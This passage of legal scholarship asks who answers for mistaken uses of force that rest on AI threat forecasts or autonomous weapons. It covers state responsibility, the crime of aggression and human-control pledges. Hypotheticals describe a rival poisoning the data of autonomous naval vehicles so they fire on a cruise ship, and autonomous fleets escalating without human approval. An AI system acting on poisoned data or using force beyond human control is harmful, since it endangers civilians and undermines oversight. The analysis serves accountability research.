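A state remains responsible for foreseeable harm even if it did everything reasonable to prevent it, so foreseeability is a different test from negligence. Care still matters indirectly. If a state has not tested its system well enough to predict what it will do, Buchan treats almost all of the resulting harm as foreseeable. If hackers take over a system, the state that deployed it escapes responsibility only if a reasonable state would not have foreseen the interference, and thorough testing and good security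 would be its best evidence of that.

These questions matter most for automated self-defence and for accidents. When A's leader orders a strike on B, A has intended to use force against B and has caused the damage. A therefore loses arguments it might have made if its software had acted alone, and has to rely on the right of self-defence instead, although no attack was coming.

### Three standards for a mistake

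Neither the Charter nor the Commission's articles specify a standard of care, meaning how careful a state must have been for an honest mistake about an attack not to count as a breach. Deeks examined the question for AI systems and found very little scholarship or state practice on it. She describes her conclusions as tentative.

The harshest possible rule is strict liability, under which a state breaks the law whenever it uses force against an attack that was not real, however careful it was. The words "if an armed attack occurs" support this reading because they refer to an attack, not to a belief in one. Responding to Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* proposes a strict rule for such mistakes. Strict liability is also fair to the victim, which did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the mistake. The objection is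 that a state that checked everything and was deceived would be in breach, just like one that invented the threat.

Milanovic has tentatively suggested a limited excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes. The excuse would apply only if the state believed it was under attack and a reasonable state with the same information would have believed so too. He has in mind on-the-spot reactions, made with no time to deliberate, to a danger that appears to meet the *Caroline* formula. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, similarly judges a state's decision by the information it had at the time.

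Deeks also thinks the existing standard is probably good faith and objective reasonableness. She thinks a state using AI would need enough good data, robust testing in realistic conditions and a legal review to meet it. Because a mistaken resort to force can do so much damage, she would also have the state demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers try to break into it, and run it against an opposing AI system before deployment. If states think reasonableness doesn't require all this, she proposes that they change the law to a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that does.

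Under her approach, the state that used force would have to prove that its mistake was reasonable. Even if it did, it might still have to pay for the damage, although lawyers dispute this. Making A pay without blaming it would be a sensible compromise, since B would not bear the cost of A's mistake and A would not be treated as an aggressor.

Excusing a reasonable mistake could also let both states claim to be fighting lawfully, because A's strike would be lawful and B would still have suffered what Johnston would call an armed attack. Strict liability avoids this problem. Deeks, discussing a similar case, answers that the victim should consider whether force is necessary. If A immediately explains the mistake and B believes the explanation, B has no need to strike back. That might work after a single misdirected missile, but a government whose air bases had just been destroyed would probably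 not wait for an explanation.

### What states said about Iran Air 655

The best evidence that states would excuse a reasonable mistake comes from 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had been mistaken about whether there was an armed attack. According to Deeks, who draws on Milanovic's research, Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, West Germany and Brazil seemed to agree.

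This is weak support for a general rule, because five of those seven states were close American allies and most governments are not on the list. The incident also involved a warship's crew who thought an aircraft was about to attack them, so it provides little evidence about a government that has weeks to examine a forecast.

Iran took the case to the ICJ and argued that the Americans had fired intentionally. It added in its written argument that even a mistaken identification would have involved "gross negligence and recklessness", and would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful". Buchan reads this as suggesting that negligence is enough for a breach, but "any less unlawful" fits strict liability at least as well. The two states later settled, so the Court never ruled.

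Accounts differ on whether the machine or the crew made the mistake. Buchan writes that the ship's air defence system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the system identified it correctly and the crew rejected the identification. Under strict liability the United States would be responsible either way, which is consistent with Johnston's position. If reasonable mistakes are excusable, the outcome could depend on which account is correct. The crew would have to justify overruling a correct identification or, if it accepted a wrong one, show that the system had been reliable enough to trust.

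The ICJ had another chance to rule on mistakes in a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria over the Bakassi Peninsula. Nigeria had sent troops there, and argued that if the land was not its own, it had acted on an "honest belief" or a "reasonable mistake". In 2002 the Court held that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon, but did not decide whether Nigeria had breached the ban on force.

### The test in *Oil Platforms*

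The ICJ came closer to the question in its judgment on American attacks against Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States argued that a treaty between the two countries gave it "a measure of discretion" when it acted in good faith to protect its security. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the necessity requirement for self-defence is "strict and objective", with no room for such discretion. A's leader therefore could not justify a strike merely by showing that they sincerely believed it was necessary, whether that belief came from an adviser, instinct or software.

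The International Court of Justice also required strong evidence in *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003). According to the summary, the United States had to show that it had been attacked and that Iran was responsible. After a mine damaged an American warship in April 1988, searchers found other mines in the same area with serial numbers matching those on mines from an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time. If matching serial numbers did not establish who had carried out a past attack, an unexplained 90 per cent estimate would be a poor basis for claiming that a future attack was certain.

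Before it attacked the platforms, the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about the mines, but never about the military role it said the platforms had. The Court took this as a sign that attacking the platforms had not been necessary. It also noted that American forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity". A government that attacked because of an AI warning it had never raised with its rival would be open to a similar objection.

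The phrase "strict and objective" doesn't necessarily rule out an excuse for reasonable mistakes, since reasonableness is also an objective test. The burden of proof is a bigger obstacle to such an excuse, and it favours strict liability. If A must prove that B attacked it, A will always lose when B did not, however convincing the evidence looked at the time. But the United States did not argue that it had been reasonably deceived about Iran's role, so the judgment doesn't settle how the Court would treat a state that had been.

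### Three accidents under water

Deeks tests these standards on three hypothetical scenarios in which something goes wrong. Each involves a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that patrol without a crew and fire missiles on their own when they detect an attack or an imminent threat.

In the scenario about a flawed system, the vehicles mistake two foreign warships' peaceful passage through the owner's territorial waters for the start of an attack, and sink both ships. Under strict liability, the owner has clearly broken the law. Under the reasonableness standard, which excuses reasonable mistakes, it may not have, if it can prove that it took reasonable precautions when it built and tested the fleet. It would probably fail the abundance-of-caution standard, because the thorough testing that standard requires should have revealed the fault. Deeks thinks the outcome under the reasonableness standard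 would presumably be the same if the AI had only advised a person, who then ordered the attack.

In the poisoned system scenario, a rival corrupts the data behind the owner's vehicles, which then mistake a third country's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on land. Under strict liability, the owner would again be responsible unless it had some separate excuse. Under a reasonableness standard, the timing of the poisoning matters. If it happened before the owner's final tests, the owner is probably responsible, assuming that reasonable security would have prevented it and reasonable tests would have exposed it. If the rival got in after the tests, despite reasonable security, the owner has a better case that it is not responsible. Under an abundance of caution standard, the owner would be excused only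 if its security was very strong and no reasonable state would have expected the rival to have the skill to defeat it.

The owner might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. Since poisoning is a known danger of AI, some lawyers would say any state using such a fleet has accepted that risk.

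Human authorisation would make force majeure even harder to plead. If the poisoned system had only produced a warning, a leader could have declined to act on it. The state could then hardly argue that obeying the ban on force had been impossible.

The rival might be responsible too. Deeks thinks it would at least have violated the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and that the argument that it breached Article 2(4) is stronger if it could foresee that the vehicles might fire. Buchan takes a similar view of a state that tricks another's drone into misidentifying its targets, since any reasonable state would expect the drone to attack something. He would also hold the deploying state responsible if it should have foreseen the trick.

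In the last scenario, two fleets that have never met escalate without any fault in their programming. One state's vehicles approach another's just outside its own territorial waters and scan them with sonar. The second fleet jams the sonar. The first has learned to treat jamming as hostile, so it fires warning shots. The second has learned to defend itself against anything that shoots towards it, so it sinks the first.

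Under strict liability, the result would depend on whether the warning shots were an armed attack, though Deeks does not work it out. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, and on that view the second state had no right to respond with missiles. Under a reasonableness standard, Deeks thinks the better argument is that both states failed to meet it, because so many such vehicles are now in use that the escalation was foreseeable. In 2015 the escalation might have been unusual enough to count as force majeure. The case against both states is easier to make under an abundance of caution standard, since each should have tested its fleet against an opposing one. A person who had to approve the warning shots might have noticed that jamming is not especially threatening.

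### State A's strike on State B

In the invented case, B had no plan to attack. A's leader ordered a strike after reading that there was a 90 per cent chance of an attack within 60 days. Under strict liability, A broke the law.

A would also fail Milanovic's test. Its leader may have been honest, but a reasonable government would have asked what the 90 per cent figure was based on. A had time to ask, so this was not the kind of on-the-spot reaction that Milanovic would excuse.

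More fundamentally, a mistake about the facts can excuse A only if its strike would have been lawful had the facts been as A believed. On Roscini's strict reading, A's forecast would not have shown that an attack was imminent, even if it had been well founded. Treating a high probability as imminence is a mistake about the law, and none of the three standards would excuse it.

Abundance of caution would also require A to show very high confidence in its forecasting system, which A probably couldn't do with so few past attacks to test the system on. If states adopted this standard for decision-support systems, it could come close to ruling out such forecasts as the main basis for using force.

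The leader's signature does not excuse A under any of these standards, because a leader is an organ of the state and the leader's mistake is therefore A's mistake. If approval were an excuse in itself, a government could avoid responsibility for a bad warning by finding someone to sign it.

Careful checking by people could matter if the danger were much more imminent. Suppose A's system reports that B is preparing to launch missiles within the hour. Officers check satellite images and intercepted messages that the system did not use, and both support the warning. A's lawyers consider the alternatives, and its leader telephones B's president but cannot get through. A then destroys the launchers and later learns that B was rehearsing a launch.

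A is still in breach under strict liability. Under Milanovic's test it has a good argument, at least among lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence. Abundance of caution would also require A to show that it had tested the system thoroughly before the crisis. If the leader had instead approved the strike after 30 seconds, without anyone looking at the other evidence, A could rely only on the quality of its software. It would also have to explain why it had not made quick checks that were available.

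The record of those checks could also count against A. If an analyst had written that the activity looked like a rehearsal and nobody had followed up, B would cite the note as proof that A's belief was unreasonable. A government might be tempted to keep doubts out of the file, but an empty file would not help A if it has to prove that its mistake was reasonable.

It is unclear how far good checks during a crisis could make up for poor testing beforehand. Deeks's requirements mostly concern what a state does before it deploys a system, while Milanovic's test concerns what the state believed when it used force. A court could reasonably expect care at both stages, because even a conscientious leader can't find out in an hour how often a system gives false alarms.

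## Which individuals can be held to account

State A may owe State B reparation for its strike, but criminal punishment is for individuals, and a court can normally impose it only on a person who acted with a guilty mind. A's leader may therefore be innocent of any crime even though A has broken the law.

### Why a crime needs a human being

Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a state of mind, called *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Depending on the crime, that state of mind can be intending a result, knowing that it will happen or knowingly taking a risk. A conviction can deprive a person of their liberty, so courts require stronger proof to convict than to award damages, as *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) points out.

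Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, studies how these rules apply when AI contributes to war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. A person who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime is responsible for it, much as if they had pulled a trigger. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when a system acts unpredictably and causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Some scholars would consider punishing the AI itself, but Coco rejects this because he thinks AI lacks the awareness that guilt requires and cannot suffer from punishment. The International Criminal Court, the permanent court for the gravest international crimes, could not try an AI system anyway, because its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, allows only human beings to be defendants.

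Human authorisation therefore matters more in criminal law than for state responsibility. If A's software had launched the missiles on its own, a prosecutor would have to find somebody who intended the launch or knew it would happen. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats a state's responsibility for such a system as settled, but describes the guilty-mind problem as "more stubborn", partly because a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before it does harm. In the invented case, A's leader ordered the strike and so clearly meant to use force, but there would still be a dispute about what the leader knew.

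### The crime of aggression

Starting an unlawful war can be a crime even if the attacking forces obey every rule on how to fight. The Allies tried German and Japanese leaders for this after the Second World War, when it was called "crimes against peace". States included it in the Rome Statute in 1998 as the crime of aggression, but did not agree on its definition until a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010.

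Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, quoted in the Coalition for the ICC's *What is the crime of aggression?*, defines the crime. A state must have used armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter, and the breach must be "manifest" by its "character, gravity and scale". The accused must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the attack while "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action.

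*Aggression and Atrocity* explains that a leader can be guilty of aggression only if the state has broken the law. If State A's mistake was reasonable, and the law excuses states for reasonable mistakes, then State A has not broken the law and its leader is not guilty of aggression.

Because of the word "effectively", real power matters more than a title. A president and a defence minister who decide together could both qualify, while a monarch who signs every order as a formality might not. The analyst who passed on the 90 per cent figure does not qualify, but a president who habitually approves whatever the software recommends does, because the president still has the power to refuse.

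In an interview with Harikrishna (2025), *Can the ICC Prosecute Aggression When Sovereignty Shields the Aggressors?*, the legal scholar Carrie McDougall explained that only some breaches of the ban on force amount to the crime of aggression. The word "manifest" in the definition excludes small incidents, such as a brief exchange of fire at a border. Many lawyers think it also excludes force whose legality is genuinely disputed. The *Amendments to the Elements of Crimes* (2017), which help the ICC's judges apply the definition, describe "manifest" as an objective standard. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused considered whether the attack was lawful, so a leader cannot escape liability simply by saying they never thought about the law.

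If A destroyed several of B's air bases, the gravity and scale would probably be sufficient, so the argument would be about the attack's character. Most lawyers consider force unlawful when the expected attack is not imminent, which favours the prosecution. The defence could cite the few states that claim a wider right, and Schmitt's view that a lawyer could make a reasonable case for or against the lawfulness of Israel's strikes in June 2025. It would also cite Article 22, which requires judges to interpret an ambiguous definition of a crime in the accused's favour. That rule applies to the crime's definition, not to the Charter's rules on self-defence, but the definition depends on those rules.

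### Limits on the court's jurisdiction

The ICC can try few leaders for aggression. Its jurisdiction over the crime began on 17 July 2018. Unless the UN Security Council refers the case, the court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of a state that has not joined the Rome Statute, or on such a state's territory. Without a referral, both A and B would therefore have to be members. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the court would need a referral to try anyone for aggression over the strikes of 2025 and 2026. The United States could veto that referral.

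Member states can opt out in advance of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression. According to the Coalition for the ICC, member states disagree about whether this jurisdiction covers members that have not ratified the Kampala amendments. Without a referral, the prosecutor must give the Security Council six months to decide whether there was an act of aggression. If the Council makes no finding, the prosecutor needs permission from the court's judges to investigate. States reviewed the rules at a special session in July 2025 but left these limits in place.

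After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, these limits meant that the ICC could not charge anyone with aggression. Gordon's *Charging Aggression as a Crime against Humanity?* revisits a proposal by Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, to charge an unlawful war as a crime against humanity instead. Sceptics reply that aggression typically targets armed forces, whereas crimes against humanity involve attacks on civilians. The proposal would not help much if A's missiles hit only air bases.

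A's own courts might be a better prospect. Some states have made aggression a crime under national law, and a new government could prosecute the old leader.

### Knowledge and mistakes

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule sets a different standard. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and knows a fact if they are aware of it. For a consequence, it is enough that the person is aware it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Coco, ICC judges have generally required a high degree of certainty. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani (2025) also reads Article 30 as excluding recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk), citing the court's *Katanga* case.

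To be guilty of aggression, the accused must have known the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the UN Charter and those that made the violation manifest. They need not have known that the use of force was illegal.

Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact only if the accused therefore lacked the required state of mind, but the mistake does not have to be reasonable. An honest but careless belief that B was about to attack could therefore excuse A's leader, even though it would not excuse A under any of the standards proposed for states. Judges may still infer that a leader did not hold a belief for which there was almost no evidence. A mistake about the law is rarely an excuse.

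### Three versions of State A's leader

Suppose the software had passed years of independent testing, and the leader sincerely believed its warning. On Roscini's strict reading, the strike would have been unlawful even if the warning had been right, so the mistake about B's plans is no better a defence for the leader than for A. The leader also knew the facts that made the strike unlawful: the attack might be weeks away, and A had neither confronted B nor gone to the Security Council. The leader's best defence would be that the violation was not manifest.

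The result would probably be different if the same system had reported that B would launch missiles within the hour. If the report had been true, a strike might have been lawful as anticipatory self-defence, so the leader's honest belief would be a good defence. The leader would have known that the system could be wrong, but being aware of a one-in-ten chance that no attack is coming is very different from knowing that no attack is coming.

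Suppose the system gave this one-hour warning, but officials had told the leader that eight of its last ten warnings were false. In a similar scenario of Coco's, a general under pressure to get results deploys an autonomous weapon, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty of a war crime if recklessness is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, in line with a Red Cross commentary on the 1977 treaty that defines the crime.

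That argument does not apply to aggression, because no special rule replaces Article 30's requirement of knowledge. A leader who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a false alarm still does not know that it is one. A prosecutor could answer that the leader knew there was no sound evidence of an attack, and that this lack of evidence made the strike unlawful. The ICC has never tried anyone for aggression, so it has not settled the point. With the original 60-day warning, the prosecutor could instead argue that the leader knew there was time to try something else.

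In the last version, the leader wants B's territory and uses the forecast as a pretext. This is the simplest case legally, because a leader who knows that B is not about to attack cannot claim to have been mistaken. But that knowledge is difficult to prove, because the forecast looks like honest grounds for war. Records of how officials used the software could expose the pretext. If they show that the leader saw 14 low estimates and then quoted the only high one, a court could infer that the leader did not believe it. Wanting the territory would not be enough to prove guilt, because a leader can want a war and also believe that an attack is coming.

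### Whether to require less than knowledge

Coco suggests that states consider lowering the mental threshold for some AI-enabled crimes. He also summarises Christine Carpenter's proposal for strict liability for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind. Whether an attack counts as ultrahazardous would depend on the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could remove it and how uncommon the activity is.

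Carpenter's article is about adapting the crime of aggression, so her proposal is directly relevant to A's leader. But the objection to strict liability is stronger for leaders than for states, because a leader who had made every available check could go to prison. States would also have to amend the Rome Statute, because Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

Accepting recklessness would be a more moderate change. It would cover the leader who ignored eight false warnings, but might not cover one who trusted the software too much to notice any risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* describes a similar problem that Marta Bo identified in her research on attacks against civilians. Bo found that even lower standards of intent might not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because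 the technology changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks.

### The incentive not to ask

A rule that punishes people for what they know also gives them a reason to avoid finding out. *I Plead Ignorance* (Kwik, 2026) makes this argument about autonomous weapons. Modern AI is unpredictable, so a commander may be unaware of a danger to civilians even after an incident in which civilians died. Kwik models how hearing of the incident changes the commander's state of mind. If an investigation revealed a fault, the commander would knowingly be taking a risk by using the weapon again, so a commander who does not investigate is harder to convict. Criminal law can therefore reward commanders for neglecting their duty under the laws of war to take constant care to spare civilians.

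A's leader also has an incentive not to ask how often the system has been wrong if they expect the answer to be "often". The leader's interests may then conflict with the state's. If the law excuses reasonable mistakes by states, A will need evidence that it tested its system properly, but its leader may be less likely to be held to account if they haven't seen the results.

Kwik's argument about repeated incidents applies less well to false warnings. A commander can infer from civilian deaths that something may be wrong with a weapon, but a false warning that nobody acted on does no visible damage. Leaders also have no equally settled duty to review old forecasts. A government could create one by requiring officials to report every failed warning to the leader in writing. A leader who had read the report could not plausibly claim ignorance of the failures. One who refused to read it would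 look suspicious, but it is unclear whether deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under Article 30.

### Developers, suppliers and advisers

Many people contributed to A's strike. Programmers chose the training data, a company sold the system, officials tested it and analysts passed on its estimate. Coco discusses this "problem of many hands" and describes several ways of holding them responsible for war crimes. People who share a criminal plan can be joint perpetrators if each makes an essential contribution. A developer far from the battlefield can be guilty of assisting, although the ICC requires that they acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. A supplier can also be guilty if it intentionally contributes to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends.

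Very little of this applies to aggression, because Article 25(3 bis) of the Rome Statute extends the leadership requirement to accomplices. A president and a defence minister could be joint perpetrators, but an engineer who falsified test results to help them start a war could not be guilty even of assisting.

Holding superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes is not much more useful. Coco doubts that software can count as a subordinate, and a human subordinate who committed aggression would have to be a leader too. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that judges should adapt the rules on commanders and accomplices to AI that recommends targets, rather than impose strict liability. Their approach might help after a strike like the one at Minab, but it could not make A's analysts or suppliers guilty of aggression.

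After the Second World War, American prosecutors charged executives of the arms manufacturer Krupp with crimes against peace, including as accessories. Calderon-Meza uses the case in *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* to argue that people outside government can still face prosecution. The case is weak support for this argument, because the judges acquitted the Krupp defendants of those charges and the Rome Statute now limits the crime of aggression to leaders. A company's chief executive would count as a leader only if they effectively directed a state's policy, and selling a government a forecasting system is not enough.

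Even deliberate sabotage might not make a technician guilty of aggression. In another of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's targeting system so that it will bomb civilians. He thinks the specialist could be guilty of a war crime. But a specialist in State C who corrupted A's warning system to make A attack B could not be guilty of aggression, because the specialist is not a leader. C's president might be, on the theory that the president committed the crime through A's deceived leader. That would stretch the definition of aggression, which states wrote mainly for leaders who direct their own state's attack.

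Developers could still face other penalties. An engineer who falsified test results might be guilty of fraud under national law. But Coco notes that makers of autonomous weapons typically owe no duty of care to the forces that use them or to potential victims, and negligence is generally not enough for an international crime. If the same is true of warning systems, a company that tested its product badly might be accountable only to the government that bought it.

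### The moral crumple zone

Because so few people can be guilty of aggression, the person who approved a strike may take the blame for failures that others caused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators received much of the blame, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

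Like Elish's operators, a duty officer who has three minutes to confirm a missile warning has little control over the system but formal responsibility for the answer. A president has much more control and can decide which system to use, what evidence to demand and whether to wait. It would be fair to blame A's leader for acting on an unexplained number when there was time to question it. Leaders can also shift blame onto an analyst or the software.

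The requirement of a guilty mind protects some approvers from unfair conviction, since an approver who was deceived may lack the necessary knowledge. It does not protect them from dismissal or public disgrace, and an acquittal does not correct the faults that misled them.

### Deciding in advance who answers for the software

Mitja Sienknecht, who studies AI in decisions about war, proposes "proxy responsibility" to fill such gaps. Software can influence a decision to use force but cannot bear responsibility for it, so people connected with the software should take on that responsibility.

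This could work as a rule within a government. A's defence ministry might make one official answerable for the training data, another for the tests and another for how the estimate reaches the leader. Each would have a reason to be careful, and investigators of a mistaken strike would know whom to question.

Making an official answerable for a system's tests could not work as a rule of criminal law, because nobody can have a guilty mind on a machine's behalf. It could also create new moral crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. If the official had no time to run the tests and no power to delay the system's use, the ministry would only have decided in advance whom to blame.

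*Integrators at war* (2026), by Dennis Müller, Maurice Chiodo and Sienknecht, suggests who might take on some of these duties. It distinguishes developers, who build the AI, from users, such as political leaders and their advisers. "Integrators" work between these two groups, fitting the system into a government's existing work. They can include project managers, lawyers and experts in how people use technology. They tell developers what leaders need, and tell leaders what the software cannot do. An earlier version of the article observed that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", which overlooks integrators.

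Müller and colleagues give an example that did not involve AI. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. This happened because one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact after an automatic suggestion, not because the app's encryption had failed. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger of using ordinary phones and a public app for such discussions. The reported failure at Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the main target database, was also partly a failure of integration.

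Müller and colleagues recommend that when a government adapts a commercial language model, integrators first ask whether the government should use it for decisions about war at all. If the government goes ahead, integrators should explain the model's limits to users, record its inputs and outputs, and set up a way to shut it down. They might also require several independent human checks before an attack based on the model's advice.

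These measures would make it easier to hold leaders to account. The records could show that a leader had used a forecast as a pretext, and a written warning about a known fault would make it harder for the leader to claim ignorance. Integrators would be harder to hold to account, because they could not be guilty of aggression unless they were also leaders. Müller and colleagues add that advice to strike first is almost impossible to prove wrong afterwards.

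Integrators also have less power than the people they advise. Müller and colleagues warn that leaders could overrule them, dismiss those who work as outside consultants, or secretly use the public version of a model instead. They want governments to treat the integrator's job as complex and safety-critical, not as a junior technical post. To be held fairly to account for a system, integrators would also need the power to delay its use and to send objections directly to the leader. A leader who overruled such an objection could not claim ignorance of the faults it described, but could still claim ignorance of faults the integrators had missed.

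## Existing rules that require a human decision

State A's leader could start a war based on a forecast because A's law gave one person that power. National law determines who may authorise force, and lawmakers generally assumed this would be a human. International promises to keep humans in control are recent and far more definite about nuclear weapons than about other kinds of force.

### Who may order a strike

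The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the President commander-in-chief. According to James Madison's notes on the drafting, the President was to keep the power "to repel sudden attacks". Presidents have since claimed much broader power to use force. Justice Department lawyers developed a test under which the President may use force without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and the expected fighting is too limited in nature, scope and duration to count as a war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves.

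An AI assessment could therefore affect whether the President or Congress makes the decision. A warning that an attack is hours away supports a President's claim to be repelling it, and a prediction that the fighting would last a week supports the claim that it would not be a war in the constitutional sense. If either estimate is wrong, the President could make a decision that belonged to Congress. The War Powers Resolution recognises an emergency only after an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces, so a forecast would not qualify, but presidents have not accepted that limit as binding.

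In Britain, ministers decide whether to use military force, exercising powers in the monarch's name. No statute requires Parliament's consent. The Cabinet Manual of 2011 records a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate before the government commits troops, except in an emergency. In 2013 MPs voted by 285 to 272 against a motion on military action in Syria, and the government dropped the plan. In 2018 Theresa May's government joined air strikes on Syria without asking MPs first. A government that received a high-confidence warning of attack would find it easier to invoke the emergency exception.

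### Whether relying on software is delegation

Neither country's rules specify how far the person who authorises force may rely on a machine. In her contribution to Erskine's policy report, Deeks urges senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards.

US Presidents have delegated decisions about force before, but to people rather than to automated self-defence systems. In the late 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. The general US statute on presidential delegation lets a President pass functions to heads of departments and other officials whom the Senate has confirmed, and software cannot hold such an office. A government lawyer might argue that a President who sets the conditions for firing in advance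 has not delegated anything. That is reasonable for a system that intercepts incoming missiles, but much less convincing for one that launches a counter-attack on another country, since nobody would have judged the facts of that crisis.

Using a decision-support system does not formally delegate the decision, because the leader still gives the order. The harder case is a leader who considers only the software's recommendation before signing. American administrative law has a principle for a similar situation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees at a livestock market, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an official who has to decide on the evidence must actually consider it. But when the case returned to the Court in 1941, the justices said that nobody should have questioned the official about how he had reached his decision.

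Courts are even less likely to examine how a decision to use force was made. American judges usually dismiss challenges to military action without deciding whether it was lawful, and British judges treat going to war as a matter for the government. A court would almost certainly accept an authorisation signed by a leader who had read only one number from the AI's assessment. Any real check on the quality of the decision would have to come from the legislature or from inside the government.

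### What legislators can see

Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) explains why legislators would struggle to provide that check. One black box is the opaque AI system, and the other is the secrecy around national security. Members of Congress who get past the secrecy may find that the agency cannot explain its own system. In Erskine's report, Sarah Logan adds that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine the data behind language models they buy from companies, so the supplier may hold part of the explanation.

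Access also does not guarantee scrutiny. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in 2002, members could read a classified intelligence estimate of about 90 pages that recorded the disagreements between agencies. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. British MPs had even less information in 2013. The government published a short letter in which the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee said it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack. MPs still refused to support military action, so a legislature can refuse without seeing the underlying evidence. But they had no way to test the chairman's assessment, and they would still have had none if the letter had reported that software put the probability at 90 per cent.

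Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest national security AI somewhat like covert action, which under US law the President must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. For threat assessment, this would be most useful before a crisis, when a committee could ask how often a system had given false warnings, who had tested it and whether the President's advisers knew the results. But the committee could not ask outside experts for help with classified answers, and covert-action law lets the President limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members of Congress.

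### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement with no legal force. It covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not have broken it.

France and Britain have made a broader promise to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Biden administration used almost the same wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments a leader receives. The policy does not specify how much involvement is enough, so an analyst who forwarded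 a machine's estimate without checking it would arguably count as involved. A later government could also change these policies.

The US Congress has legislated only narrowly on the subject. Its defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty, and the principle concerns what happens after the President has decided. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have barred spending on nuclear launches by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

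American commanders have interpreted human control as allowing extensive AI advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command and control but must never make the decisions. Since the President can order a nuclear strike without any other official's agreement, human control may mean that one person decides within a few minutes, using an assessment made by AI.

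In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. It demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

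The preamble mentions distorted decision-making, shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs, which shows that the drafters were considering advice as well as launch orders. The operative paragraphs are less specific, so a government could claim to comply if a person supervised the system, even if that person barely understood its warnings.

The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and none of the nuclear-armed states, whose weapons the resolution concerns, voted in favour. Britain and France had already promised human control in terms at least as broad as the resolution's, so they are unlikely to have objected to the principle itself.

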